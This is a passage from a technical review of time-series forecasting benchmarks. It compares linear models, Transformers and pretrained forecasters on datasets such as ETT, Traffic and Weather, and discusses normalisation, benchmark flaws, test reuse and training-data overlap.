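The paper measures improvement by the best of the three linear models in each cell, which slightly favors them. But even individually, NLinear had a lower squared error than FEDformer in all 36 cells, DLinear in 35 and the plain layer in 33. On Electricity at 720 steps, DLinear had 140,000 parameters and took 0.4 milliseconds per forecast, while FEDformer had 20.7 million and took 40.5 milliseconds.

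### Unequal windows and copied scores

The linear models received 336 past steps and the Transformers 96, and on ETTh1 this difference decided the result. In another test in the same paper, the plain linear layer received only 96 hours, and its errors at the four horizons were 0.400, 0.438, 0.479 and 0.515, each higher than FEDformer's (0.376, 0.420, 0.459 and 0.506). SparseTSF, which is also a linear map, had average errors of 0.635 on Traffic and 0.222 on Electricity with 96 hours of history, about 4% above FEDformer's on both.

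However, FEDformer still had a higher error than DLinear when it was given more history. With 336 hours of Traffic data and a horizon of 96, Nie and colleagues measured an error of 0.597 for FEDformer and 0.410 for DLinear. FEDformer's average error on Traffic was 0.604 even when they used the best of six window lengths at each horizon. So the 2022 result holds as a comparison of models at window lengths that suit them. It doesn't show that a linear layer extracts more information from the same 96 values, and on ETTh1 the linear layer extracted less.

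The other weakness is that Zeng and colleagues ran only one of the five Transformers, Pyraformer, themselves. They took the scores of FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans from the FEDformer paper, so differences in code and tuning may account for part of the gaps. Copying scores can also spread errors. For Pyraformer on influenza at 24 weeks, Zeng and colleagues list an MSE of 1.420 and an MAE of 2.012, and Nie and colleagues reprinted both. The two numbers can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, here 4.05.

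### What the early Transformers used

Attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so a Transformer gets order information only from extra position signals or from tokens that span several steps. Zeng and colleagues suspected that Transformer forecasters lost much of this information, and tested this by shuffling the input values. On Exchange, shuffling made almost no difference to the Transformers. The table shows the average increase in error on ETTh1 from shuffling and from swapping the first and second halves of the window.

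| Model | All values shuffled | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 81% | 4.8% |
| FEDformer | 73% | 3.4% |
| Autoformer | 57% | 0.5% |
| Informer | 2% | 0.2% |

Informer was almost insensitive to input order, but FEDformer depended on it almost as much as the linear layer did. The claim that Transformers in general lose temporal order therefore holds for Informer and for the Exchange data, but is weak elsewhere. Swapping the two halves of the input window did little harm to any model, probably because each half lasts a whole number of days at both window lengths in the paper, so every reading keeps its hour of the day.

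Another test moved the input window 96 hours further into the past while keeping the same 720 target hours. FEDformer's error rose from 0.251 to 0.265 on Electricity and from 0.631 to 0.645 on Traffic. The paper takes this as a sign that the models capture only general periodic information. But the test included no linear model, and a four-day delay would only slightly raise the error of any good forecaster of a stable daily cycle.

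The most direct evidence against attention comes from dismantling Informer. Zeng and colleagues first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, then removed the remaining blocks except for the embedding (the layer that turns the readings at each time step into a vector), and finally kept a single linear layer. All versions had 96 hours of history. These are the MSEs on ETTh1:

| Version | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 | Average |
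|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.865 | 1.008 | 1.107 | 1.181 | 1.040 |
| Linear layers in place of attention | 0.613 | 0.759 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.799 |
| Embedding and linear layers | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.821 | 1.051 | 0.753 |
| One linear layer | **0.400** | **0.438** | **0.479** | **0.515** | **0.458** |

Removing attention lowered the average error by 0.24. The last step lowered it by 0.30, but it changed how the model handles channels as well as the number of layers. Informer's embedding mixes all seven channels into one vector, while the single linear layer forecasts each channel from its own past. Much of Informer's error may therefore have come from mixing channels. Researchers tested this possibility with the next generation of Transformers.

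Small datasets probably don't explain the poor results of FEDformer and Autoformer, two of the Transformers. When Zeng and colleagues cut the Traffic training data from about 12,300 hours to one year, the two models' errors fell in seven of eight cases. This suggests that more data of the same kind would not have helped them, though one year may also be a cleaner sample than 17 months.

### The reply from PatchTST

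PatchTST forecasts each channel separately, as the linear models do, and uses patches as tokens. With 336 past steps as input (104 weeks for influenza), it had a lower average error than DLinear on all eight datasets in the paper by Nie and colleagues. Their table omits NLinear. Adding the NLinear scores from 2022, which used the same window length on the main datasets, changes the comparison. The last column comes from Nie and colleagues' test without instance normalisation.

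| Dataset | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST | PatchTST without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | **0.413** | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.343 | **0.331** | 0.463 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.366 | **0.352** | 0.371 |
| ETTm2 | 0.267 | **0.258** | **0.258** | 0.272 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.230 | **0.229** |
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.169 | **0.162** | 0.163 |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.433 | **0.396** | 0.452 |
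| Influenza | 2.169 | 1.731 | **1.539** | 4.260 |

On ETTh2, PatchTST's error is 23% below DLinear's but only 4% below NLinear's. PatchTST ties with NLinear on ETTm2 and is slightly behind it on ETTh1. Most of PatchTST's apparent advantage on these sets came from removing each window's level, which NLinear also does and DLinear doesn't.

Without normalisation, PatchTST beats DLinear only on Weather and Electricity. On Traffic, its error rises by 14% and exceeds DLinear's. Nie and colleagues describe the benefit of normalisation as slight and credit the improvement mainly to patches and channel independence. Their reading is fair for the comparison with older Transformers, which PatchTST still beats on most datasets without normalisation, but wrong for the comparison with DLinear.

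Their other tests show how much of the lead over older Transformers came from a longer history and how much from patches. On Traffic at a horizon of 96, an unpatched version had an error of 0.518 with 96 hours of history and 0.397 with 336. Adding patches to the 336-hour version lowered the error to 0.367. The longer history therefore accounted for four fifths of the total reduction and the patches for one fifth.

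Channel independence mattered even more. On Electricity, the average error was 0.162 for the full model, 0.172 without patches and 0.221 when all channels shared one attention map. On Traffic, the version with mixed channels was 62% worse over the three horizons that fitted in memory. These gaps are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes over the data in these tests and 100 in the main runs, but shorter training alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Traffic.

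The linear models already used the longer window and channel independence, so neither explains a lead over them. PatchTST adds attention over patches. When both models use normalisation, this improves results over NLinear by 9 or 10% on Traffic and Weather and by 4% on Electricity, ETTh2 and ETTm1, with no improvement on the other two ETT sets. On Traffic, PatchTST led DLinear by about 0.04 at the three shorter horizons, well outside the noise, since its standard deviation over five seeds was 0.001 or less. Patches also cut the training time on Traffic from 10,040 to 464 seconds, a large practical gain even where accuracy hardly changes.

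Nie and colleagues also pretrained PatchTST by hiding 40% of the patches and training the network to fill them in, then trained it to forecast. With 512 steps of history, pretraining lowered the average error from 0.391 to 0.382 on Traffic, from 0.159 to 0.157 on Electricity and from 0.353 to 0.341 on ETTm1, but raised it from 0.413 to 0.430 on ETTh1. ETTh1 has only a quarter as many rows as ETTm1, which may be too few for pretraining to help.

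### Why the linear models are nearly one model

DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS often appear as separate rows in results tables. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that these models differ very little.

DLinear is the easiest case because, as shown earlier, its two weight matrices combine into one. Conversely, giving both parts the same weights reduces DLinear to the plain linear layer, so the two models can express exactly the same forecasts.

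NLinear's forecast is ŷ = W(x − x_L) + x_L + b, where x_L is the last value in the window. For one future step i, with W_ij as the weight on past value j, this becomes

ŷ_i = Σ_j W_ij·x_j + (1 − Σ_j W_ij)·x_L + b_i

This is again a weighted sum plus a constant. It differs from the plain layer only in that its weights always add up to 1, because the last value gets whatever weight the first term leaves over.

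RLinear applies instance normalisation around a linear layer. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the window, its forecast is

ŷ_i = μ + σ·[Σ_j W_ij·(x_j − μ)/σ + b_i] = Σ_j W_ij·x_j + (1 − Σ_j W_ij)·μ + σ·b_i

The division by σ cancels everywhere except in the constant term. The leftover weight now goes to the mean, and is therefore spread evenly over the window, so the weights again sum to 1. RevIN, the version of instance normalisation used in RLinear, also has a learned scale and shift, but these don't enlarge the set of possible forecasts.

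FITS looks the most different because it works on frequencies. It applies a Fourier transform, a linear map on the complex coefficients, and the inverse transform. All three steps are linear, so the forecast is a linear function of the input. Toner and Darlow proved that FITS can express every linear forecast if its optional frequency filter is off and the input length is at least the forecast horizon minus 2.

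| Models | Forecasts they can express |
|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS without a filter | Any Wx + b |
| NLinear | Wx + b, with each row of W adding up to 1 |
| RLinear; DLinear or FITS with instance normalisation | Wx + σb, with each row of W adding up to 1 |

A linear model's squared error has a single minimum, so all the models in one row should reach the same solution if trained long enough. Toner and Darlow checked this on ETTh1 with a look-back of 720 and a horizon of 336. After 50 passes over the data, the weight matrices of four separately trained models looked almost identical.

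There is also no need to train. Stack the training windows as the rows of a matrix X and their targets as the rows of Y. The weights with the lowest training error have an exact formula:

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ > 0 it is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Adding a column of ones to X supplies the constant.

### Solving against training

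Toner and Darlow counted 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon in which the least-squares solutions were superior, even though they used no penalty. The margins are small. On Traffic at 96 steps, least squares had an error of 0.385 and DLinear 0.387. DLinear's standard deviation between runs was only 0.0003, so the difference is probably real, but it is too small to matter when choosing a forecaster.

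Four of the exceptions were on Exchange, and most of the others were on hourly ETT. These datasets are small or drifting, so a perfect fit to the training period is undesirable, and early stopping can act like a penalty on the weights. FITS did well on hourly ETT because its Fourier scaling happens to make the constant term train much more slowly than the weights, which limits overfitting. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, its normalised version scored 0.428, against 0.460 for the normalised least-squares solution.

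Normalisation changed the scores far more than the choice of linear architecture. These are the least-squares errors at 720 steps:

| Dataset | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | **0.460** |
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | **0.380** |
| ETTm1 | **0.413** | 0.415 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | **0.349** |
| Electricity | **0.197** | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | **0.448** |
| Weather | **0.304** | 0.307 |

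On ETTh2 the constraint cuts the error by 58%. A model that beats DLinear on ETTh2 by a wide margin may therefore do so only because DLinear has no normalisation. On Electricity the constraint raises the error slightly, perhaps because a customer's usual level helps to forecast unusual weeks.

Ait Yahia and colleagues repeated the closed-form approach in 2026 with a ridge penalty, and their code provides a check on the earlier results. At 96 steps, their full linear map and the normalised least-squares fit of 2024 agree to within 0.002 on six of the seven periodic datasets. On Weather, the error was 0.168 in 2026 and 0.141 in 2024, most likely because the 2024 fit gave each of the 21 weather variables its own weights, which is how Toner and Darlow describe channel independence for linear models. Temperature, rain and air pressure behave so differently that one shared set of weights would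 be a poor compromise. If so, using separate weights alone reduces the error on Weather by 16%, more than PatchTST's lead over NLinear there.

### How few weights are enough

Ait Yahia and colleagues also fitted a folded map, which forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days, like SparseTSF without its smoothing filter. It has 900 weights for 720 past and 720 future hours, compared with 518,400 for a full linear map. The fold used below is shorter than a day on finer data and on Weather at 96 steps.

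| Dataset | Horizon | Folded map (weights) | Full map | Cost of folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.426 (900) | 0.434 | −2% |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.383 (900) | 0.384 | 0% |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.206 (900) | 0.203 | 1.5% |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.451 (900) | 0.449 | 0.4% |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.293 (120) | 0.271 | 8% |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 0.333 (30) | 0.307 | 8% |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.198 (30) | 0.162 | 22% |
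| Weather | 96 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 | 27% |
| Weather | 720 | 0.348 (25) | 0.320 | 9% |

For hourly data a month ahead, a linear map can learn little beyond how to combine earlier days. The folded map fails on finely sampled data at short horizons because it has no access to the most recent readings at other times of day. For example, it can't use the temperature at 09:50, which is an excellent guide to the temperature at 10:00. On Weather, using folds of only two steps reduced the error to within 0.5% of the full map's.

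In another experiment, Ait Yahia and colleagues tested which part of the input matters by passing only the slowest k frequencies of a 720-hour window to the linear map. A daily wave completes 30 cycles in that window, so it has frequency 30, and sharper features of the daily pattern appear at 60, 90 and so on. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, the error was 0.71 with up to 16 frequencies, 0.51 with 32, 0.45 with 64 and 0.432 with 128, the same as for the linear map given all frequencies. The error fell most when the input began to include the daily wave. Electricity and Traffic need still higher frequencies, because rush hours make a more jagged profile than transformer temperatures do.

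A little algebra explains why linear models are so hard to beat on such data. Suppose a series consists of a straight trend plus a fixed pattern with period w. Then for any step up to one period ahead,

x_{t+h} = 2·x_{t+h−w} − x_{t+h−2w}

holds exactly. The pattern cancels to leave one copy of itself, and the difference between the two cycles supplies the trend. A linear layer can learn this rule, and with noisy data it can average over more cycles. A more complex model can gain only from what remains after trend and cycle. Much more remains in chaotic systems, and DLinear came last on five of the six simulated systems in the Hildesheim study. *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues for developing such theory, since contests between architectures have produced no consistent winner.

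### Tuned ridge regression in 2026

In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) kept the model linear, using ridge regression, and tuned the look-back length, normalisation, penalty and data augmentation (altered copies of the training data). Their models beat earlier linear forecasters on most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat Transformer, MLP and convolutional baselines on six of eight benchmarks.

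The search also showed that the best look-back doesn't always grow with the horizon. Huang and colleagues modelled it as a power of the horizon, with exponents from +0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Traffic and Exchange. Going from a horizon of 96 steps to 720 therefore multiplies the best look-back by 2.5 on ETTm2 and shrinks it by about a third on Traffic. Normalising by the most recent part of the window almost always worked better than using the whole window, which makes sense for series that drift. How much the channels should share settings varied from complete sharing to none.

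A leaderboard site lists one MSE per dataset for the tuned models, without the forecast horizon. The values are consistent with a horizon of 96 steps but not a longer one. The table compares them with the 2024 scores for normalised least squares and the scores for PatchTST with 512 past steps as input, both at a horizon of 96 steps.

| Dataset | Least squares | Tuned ridge | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
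| ETTh1 | 0.375 | **0.369** | 0.370 |
| ETTh2 | 0.270 | **0.268** | 0.274 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | 0.297 | **0.293** |
| ETTm2 | 0.162 | **0.160** | 0.166 |
| Weather | **0.141** | **0.141** | 0.149 |
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.130 | **0.129** |
| Traffic | 0.385 | 0.379 | **0.360** |

Tuning lowers the error of plain least squares by 0 to 3% on these datasets. That is enough to pass PatchTST on ETTh1 and come close on Electricity, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap on Traffic. On Exchange the tuned model scores 0.081, the same as a forecast that repeats the last value.

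What the six wins show depends on how the baselines were tuned. If ridge regression was tuned extensively while the neural networks ran at their published settings, the comparison would repeat the unequal tuning that has made new Transformers look better than they are. Tuning PatchTST's settings cut its average error in the Time-Series-Library's benchmark by 18%, far more than ridge regression gains here. The wins are good evidence that a tuned linear model beats networks as papers usually report them, but they would be evidence about the architectures only if both sides were tuned comparably.

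Results on other datasets are consistent with this. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Galindo Padilha and de Mattos Neto, 2026) tested 11 models with 16 kinds of reversible preprocessing on 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. One kind is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Choosing the best preprocessing for each series lowered errors by roughly 27 to 87%, and models without built-in preprocessing gained most. M4 consists of many short, unrelated series, so the percentages don't carry over to Traffic or Weather, but the pattern matches PatchTST's dependence on normalisation. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression outperformed iTransformer and the pretrained forecaster Chronos Base on newer benchmarks.

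### Dataset by dataset

The table gives scores from a comparison by PhaseFormer's developers, who gave every model 720 past steps as input. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce these scores. TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS are linear apart from normalisation, and the other three models are not. The last column compares the best linear score in each row with the best nonlinear one.

| Dataset | TimeBase | SparseTSF | FITS | PhaseFormer | PatchTST | iTransformer | Best linear against best other |
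|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.419 | **0.403** | 0.420 | 0.453 | +0.2% |
| ETTh2 | 0.347 | 0.345 | **0.334** | 0.346 | 0.344 | 0.392 | −2.9% |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.359 | **0.346** | 0.354 | 0.370 | +2.9% |
| ETTm2 | **0.250** | 0.252 | 0.285 | **0.250** | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0% |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.241 | **0.223** | **0.223** | 0.233 | +1.8% |
| Electricity | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.172 | **0.160** | 0.169 | 0.165 | +4.4% |
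| Traffic | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0.410 | **0.386** | 0.394 | 0.406 | +6.2% |

PhaseFormer leads or shares the lead in six rows, but its own developers ran these tests. Against PatchTST, which competes with both PhaseFormer and the linear models, the best linear model is ahead on four datasets and behind on three. iTransformer, a 2023 response to the linear models, attends across channels. It beats the best linear model only on Electricity and Traffic, by about 1% each. A window of 720 steps may not suit it, since channel-dependent models did somewhat better with short windows in the Hildesheim study.

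**The ETT sets.** Linear models match the others on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2 if they remove the window's level. On ETTm1 they are 3% behind PhaseFormer but within 1% of PatchTST, a gap too small to judge without repeated runs. The ETTh2 results deserve particular caution because FEDformer beat both PatchTST and DLinear at a horizon of 336 once Qiu and colleagues scored every test window. Even the linear models' 2022 win over the older Transformers therefore doesn't always hold on that dataset.

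On the Weather dataset, linear models with shared weights trail by 2% in this table and by more in others. The 2024 least-squares fit, which probably uses separate weights for each variable, averages 0.217 over the four horizons, lower than every score in the row. The gap therefore seems to come from making 21 different variables share one set of linear weights. A non-linear model can get around this by applying different rules to different kinds of input series.

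On Electricity, the 4% gap applies only to small linear models. Unrestricted least squares, which fits a full linear layer, averages 0.162 with normalisation and 0.160 without, matching the best networks, including PhaseFormer. TimeBase and SparseTSF lose a little accuracy by folding the window into days, and FITS loses a little by cutting off high frequencies.

**Traffic.** This is the one large dataset on which linear models consistently trail. Unrestricted least squares averages 0.410, which is 4% above PatchTST and 6% above PhaseFormer. CycleNet-Linear, which adds a learned average cycle for each sensor, gets only to 0.406. Several explanations can be ruled out:

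- All six models in the table had the same 720 hours of history.
- Normalisation makes no difference to the least-squares error on Traffic.
- Folding costs at most 2%, as Ait Yahia and colleagues point out, so the restriction to daily patterns isn't the cause.
- PatchTST forecasts each sensor from its own past, so its lead can't come from using neighbouring sensors.

The remaining possible explanation for the gap is non-linearity. A linear model gives fixed weights to the previous day and the same day a week earlier, whichever day it is forecasting. The previous day is a good guide to a Wednesday but a poor one to a Saturday, and a non-linear model can infer the day from the shape of the input window and adjust the weights. This would explain why the gap is larger on Traffic, where weekdays and weekends differ sharply, than on Electricity. Nobody has tested this directly, though a linear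 model with separate weights for each day of the week would be a simple way to do so.

The network that closes the gap may be small or fairly large. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, the PhaseFormer paper lists about 1,200 parameters on most datasets, while the released script for Traffic builds models with up to 276,000. On Traffic at 96 steps, versions with 1,700 and 37,000 parameters scored 0.361 and 0.360, so size hardly mattered at that horizon.

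On the influenza dataset, PatchTST's error was 11% below NLinear's and 29% below DLinear's, the largest relative lead over NLinear on any dataset. But the dataset has fewer than 200 test windows at every horizon, and the lead depends on normalisation, without which PatchTST's error was almost twice DLinear's. The right comparison would be with a normalised ridge regression with a tuned look-back, and until someone runs it, we can conclude little about attention from this lead.

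## What these datasets can show, and what newer benchmarks add

Linear models come close to the best networks on most of the standard datasets. Either complex networks add little to forecasting in general, or these datasets contain little that a weighted sum of past values can't capture. We need other data to tell which is true, and several groups have released new benchmarks since 2025.

### Strong, stable cycles

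Saqur and colleagues blame the datasets, in which nearly all the series contain patterns that keep repeating in the same way through the test period. They measured this repetition using autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by k steps. A daily cycle produces a peak at 24 steps in hourly data and at 144 in ten-minute data.

On Weather, 11 of the 16 listed variables peak at a lag within 11 steps of a full day in both the training and test parts. Air temperature, for example, peaks at 141 steps in training and 140 in testing. The other five variables describe wind and rain and have no stable cycle. The peak for wind speed moves from 4 steps in training to 102 in testing. ETTh1 is less regular than the paper describes, since only three of its seven channels peak at the same lag in both parts. The method may have picked up minor bumps in the curves, so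 these lags are weak evidence either way.

Their better evidence comes from autoregression (AR), a classical method that they date to 1951. It forecasts one step ahead from the last p values,

x_{t+1} = c + a₁x_t + a₂x_{t−1} + … + a_p·x_{t−p+1}

and normally reaches later steps by iteration. The table gives MSE averaged over the four horizons. Auto-AR is a version that chooses its own settings, and TimeMixer++ is a 2025 successor to TimeMixer. PatchTST appears twice, with the scores that Saqur and colleagues copied from the TimeMixer++ paper and with those from its own paper at a look-back of 336.

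| Dataset | Auto-AR | TimeMixer++ | iTransformer | PatchTST, copied | PatchTST, own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | **0.395** | 0.419 | 0.454 | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.383 | 0.391 | **0.331** |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.410 | 0.402 | **0.352** |
| ETTm2 | **0.255** | 0.269 | 0.288 | 0.290 | 0.258 |

Autoregression easily beats the copied scores, but against PatchTST's own scores it leads on two datasets and trails on two, never by much more than 5%. DLinear's scores in their table also depend on who ran the model: its average error on ETTh2 is 0.431, 0.494 or 0.563. These results suggest that autoregression matches a good Transformer on ETT. That is still remarkable for an iterative method, since researchers abandoned iteration at long horizons because errors compound.

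But they ran the test only on ETT. Its four datasets come from two recordings, and linear models already matched networks on them. The test would have been harder on Traffic, where linear models trail networks.

### Evaluating by type of series

Saqur and colleagues want researchers to retire these datasets or add others with less regular behaviour, and to choose baselines that suit each type of series. These are some of their pairings:

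| Behaviour | Example | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Global temperature | ARIMA, which applies autoregression to changes in the series |
| Seasonality | Quarterly sales | Seasonal ARIMA |
| Abrupt breaks | Policy changes | Models that switch between regimes |
| Changing volatility | Financial returns | GARCH, which forecasts the variance |
| Drifting relationships | User behaviour | Models that keep learning as data arrive |

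As the volatility row shows, a benchmark that adds volatile series also needs a score for probabilistic forecasts. GARCH forecasts how widely returns will scatter, and MSE doesn't measure how accurate that forecast is.

They also warn that a model can lead on average without being the best choice for any single dataset. Their analogy is the James-Stein estimator. Given k ≥ 3 noisy measurements y_i, each with noise variance s², it multiplies all of them by

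1 − (k − 2)s² / Σ_i y_i²

Suppose s² = 1, nine of ten true values are 0, and the tenth is 5. The factor is typically about 0.77. The total expected squared error falls from 10 to about 8.0, but the expected squared error on the tenth value rises from 1 to about 2.7. A forecaster that has learned from many series may similarly pull its forecasts for an unusual series towards typical behaviour. The analogy is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it on forecasts.

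Saqur and colleagues complain that researchers claim skill on Weather without comparing their models with specialised systems such as GraphCast, which gives reliable forecasts for 10 to 12 days. They describe the benchmark task as forecasting 30 days or more, apparently because they confuse the German data with the hourly American dataset of the same name. The German data are recorded every ten minutes, so 720 steps cover five days. Their complaint is therefore stronger than they realise, because a specialised system would be a serious competitor over the whole horizon.

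### Average error as a goal

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto object to the score more than to the data. They argue that a lower average error doesn't always mean a more useful forecast. Suppose demand is 0 all day except for one hour, when it is 1. A forecast that puts the peak an hour late is wrong by 1 twice, for a total squared error of 2. A flat forecast of 0 is wrong by 1 once, for a total of 1. The flat forecast has lower MSE and MAE, although an operator could only learn from the late one that a peak is coming.

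They would judge a forecast by how close it is to the observed values, how well it preserves structure such as trend and seasonality, and how useful it is for decisions. Measures of closeness would include scaled errors and scores for whole probability distributions.

Usefulness is easy to make precise when the costs are known. If each unit of shortfall costs c_u and each unit of surplus costs c_o, the cheapest forecast is the level that demand stays below with probability

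c_u / (c_u + c_o)

When a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, the supply level that minimizes expected cost is the 90th percentile of demand. A model with the lowest MSE forecasts something close to the mean, so a user who supplied that amount would run short far too often.

Structure is harder to score. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest computing diagnostics such as trend strength, seasonal strength and randomness on the forecasts themselves. But a good forecast of the mean should be smoother than the series, because noise is unpredictable. On a near-random walk such as Exchange, the best forecast is a flat line, which would score poorly on a test of resemblance to the data. Comparing the timing and height of daily peaks would be safer.

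Their own evidence consists of plots of the best, typical and worst ETTm2 windows for DLinear, PatchTST and three other models. The quality varies widely from window to window. They don't score any model on structure or usefulness, so it is unclear whether such scores would change a ranking.

### What the shared datasets still establish

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto grant that standardisation made results easier to compare. It also made mistakes easier to find. Researchers could see the effects of the drop-last fault and of untuned baselines because many groups had scored the same models on the same data.

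Datasets on which models tie are useful too. If autoregression comes within about 5% of PatchTST on ETT, a paper that reports a 20% gain there probably has a weak baseline or a fault in its code. Forecasting stable cycles is a narrow skill, but many people need it because electricity demand and traffic are also periodic outside benchmarks.

Separate groups using different code have found that non-linear models beat well-fitted linear ones by about 4 to 6% on Traffic. But all of these comparisons used data from the same months and the same road network, so the result may not hold for other cities.

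### Reused test periods

Researchers have been publishing scores on the same test periods since 2021. Anyone who keeps a design because it scored well on them is selecting on test data, even if every training run follows the rules. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and their scores differ only because some happen to suit those months better, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best score will be, on average, 0.013 below the true value. Running more seeds can't remove this advantage, or any other lead that depends on one test period.

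To measure specialisation to the benchmark directly, researchers would have to score the same trained models on later data from the same source, such as the unused final months of ETT. Saqur et al. and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto both warn about such specialisation, but neither group ran this test.

### Pretrained forecasters that have seen the data

There is direct evidence that some pretrained forecasters were trained on benchmark datasets. Shchur and colleagues require developers who submit a pretrained model to fev-bench to report every task whose dataset was used to train it. The overlap is 28 of 100 tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10 for TimesFM 2.5, 8 each for Toto and FlowState, 1 for TiRex, and none for Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt.

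The rule doesn't cover copies of the same data at a different sampling rate, so a model trained on the 15-minute ETT recordings could be classified as not having seen the hourly ones.

It is less clear how much exposure to a task improves a model's score. Shchur and colleagues replace the affected results with those of Chronos-Bolt. When they instead dropped the ten tasks that at least one model had seen, and left Moirai 2.0 out of the comparison, the order of the remaining models didn't change. But both methods remove the suspect scores, so comparing them can't show how much exposure raised those scores.

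GIFT-Eval is a 2024 benchmark for pretrained models. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that every pretrained model on it except Moirai 2 had test data in its training collection. This looks too broad for newer models, since Chronos-2's training data has no reported overlap with the 21 fev-bench tasks that come from GIFT-Eval's collection.

Shchur and colleagues discuss two safer designs: organisers can keep the test data secret, or collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. But developers can't examine where their model fails on secret data, and waiting for outcomes can take months.

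### fev-bench: more tasks and outside variables

Shchur and colleagues built their 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven domains, including retail, health and cloud computing. They chose horizons of 5 to 288 steps to suit each use, and tested most datasets from several starting dates, up to 20. The tasks still include ETT and the German Weather data, but these account for only seven of the 100.

Their main score for point forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). With w as the length of the seasonal cycle and t as the last observed step,

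MASE = [(1/H) · Σ_h |ŷ_{t+h} − y_{t+h}|] / [(1/(t − w)) · Σ_{i>w} |y_i − y_{i−w}|]

The denominator is the error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made on the series' own history, so large-valued series don't dominate the average. For probabilistic forecasts, they apply the same scaling to the quantile loss,

2 · max{q(y − ŷ), (1 − q)(ŷ − y)}

averaged over the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. At q = 0.9 a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, as in the example of the operator above.

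The table gives win rates and skill scores (relative to the seasonal naive forecast) on MASE for some of the 21 models.

| Model | Kind | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | **87.2%** | **35.5%** |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 61.3% | 26.5% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees | 52.4% | 23.7% |
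| Statistical ensemble | Classical | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| PatchTST | Transformer trained on each task | 41.3% | 18.4% |
| AutoARIMA | Classical | 36.2% | 11.6% |
| Seasonal naive | No training | 20.0% | 0% |

Pretrained models lead clearly. Chronos-2's typical error is 21% below PatchTST's and 15% below CatBoost's. On the probabilistic score, the bootstrap intervals separate Chronos-2 from every other model but not TiRex from TimesFM 2.5. The ranking stays nearly the same when every domain gets equal weight.

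Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The team reports a search over preprocessing settings for the tree models, but none for PatchTST. They also limited the classical models to 1,000 past steps and a seasonal period of at most 200 steps, which rules out a daily cycle in five-minute data (288 steps). Several of fev-bench's developers, including two of its lead authors, also developed Chronos-2, although other groups' benchmarks rank that model highly too.

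The success of models pretrained on time series doesn't extend to language models adapted for forecasting. In a 2024 study cited by Saqur and colleagues, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from such systems or replaced it with a basic attention layer, and accuracy often stayed the same or improved.

fev-bench also tests something that the standard suite leaves out. In 46 tasks the models can use outside variables, such as planned promotions or weather. On the 42 tasks where these variables change over time, access to them lowered Chronos-2's error by about 10%. On the 35 tasks with several target channels, forecasting the channels jointly lowered it by only about 1%. Much of the research on the standard datasets has gone into links between channels, which are weak there, and little into information from outside.

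### TIME: new data, sorted by pattern

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They defined 98 tasks, with horizons chosen for each application, and tested 12 pretrained models without training them on the data. Each test window starts where the previous one ends, so the windows don't overlap, unlike those in the standard protocol.

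They divide each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast. For a single series, the historical scale cancels, leaving the ratio of the two forecasts' absolute errors. They do the same with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome.

Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex ranked highest, and newer versions of a model beat older ones. Qiao and colleagues conclude that recent progress is real and not just adaptation to old benchmarks. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because many of the datasets come from public portals and repositories, so a training collection could contain them even if no benchmark did.

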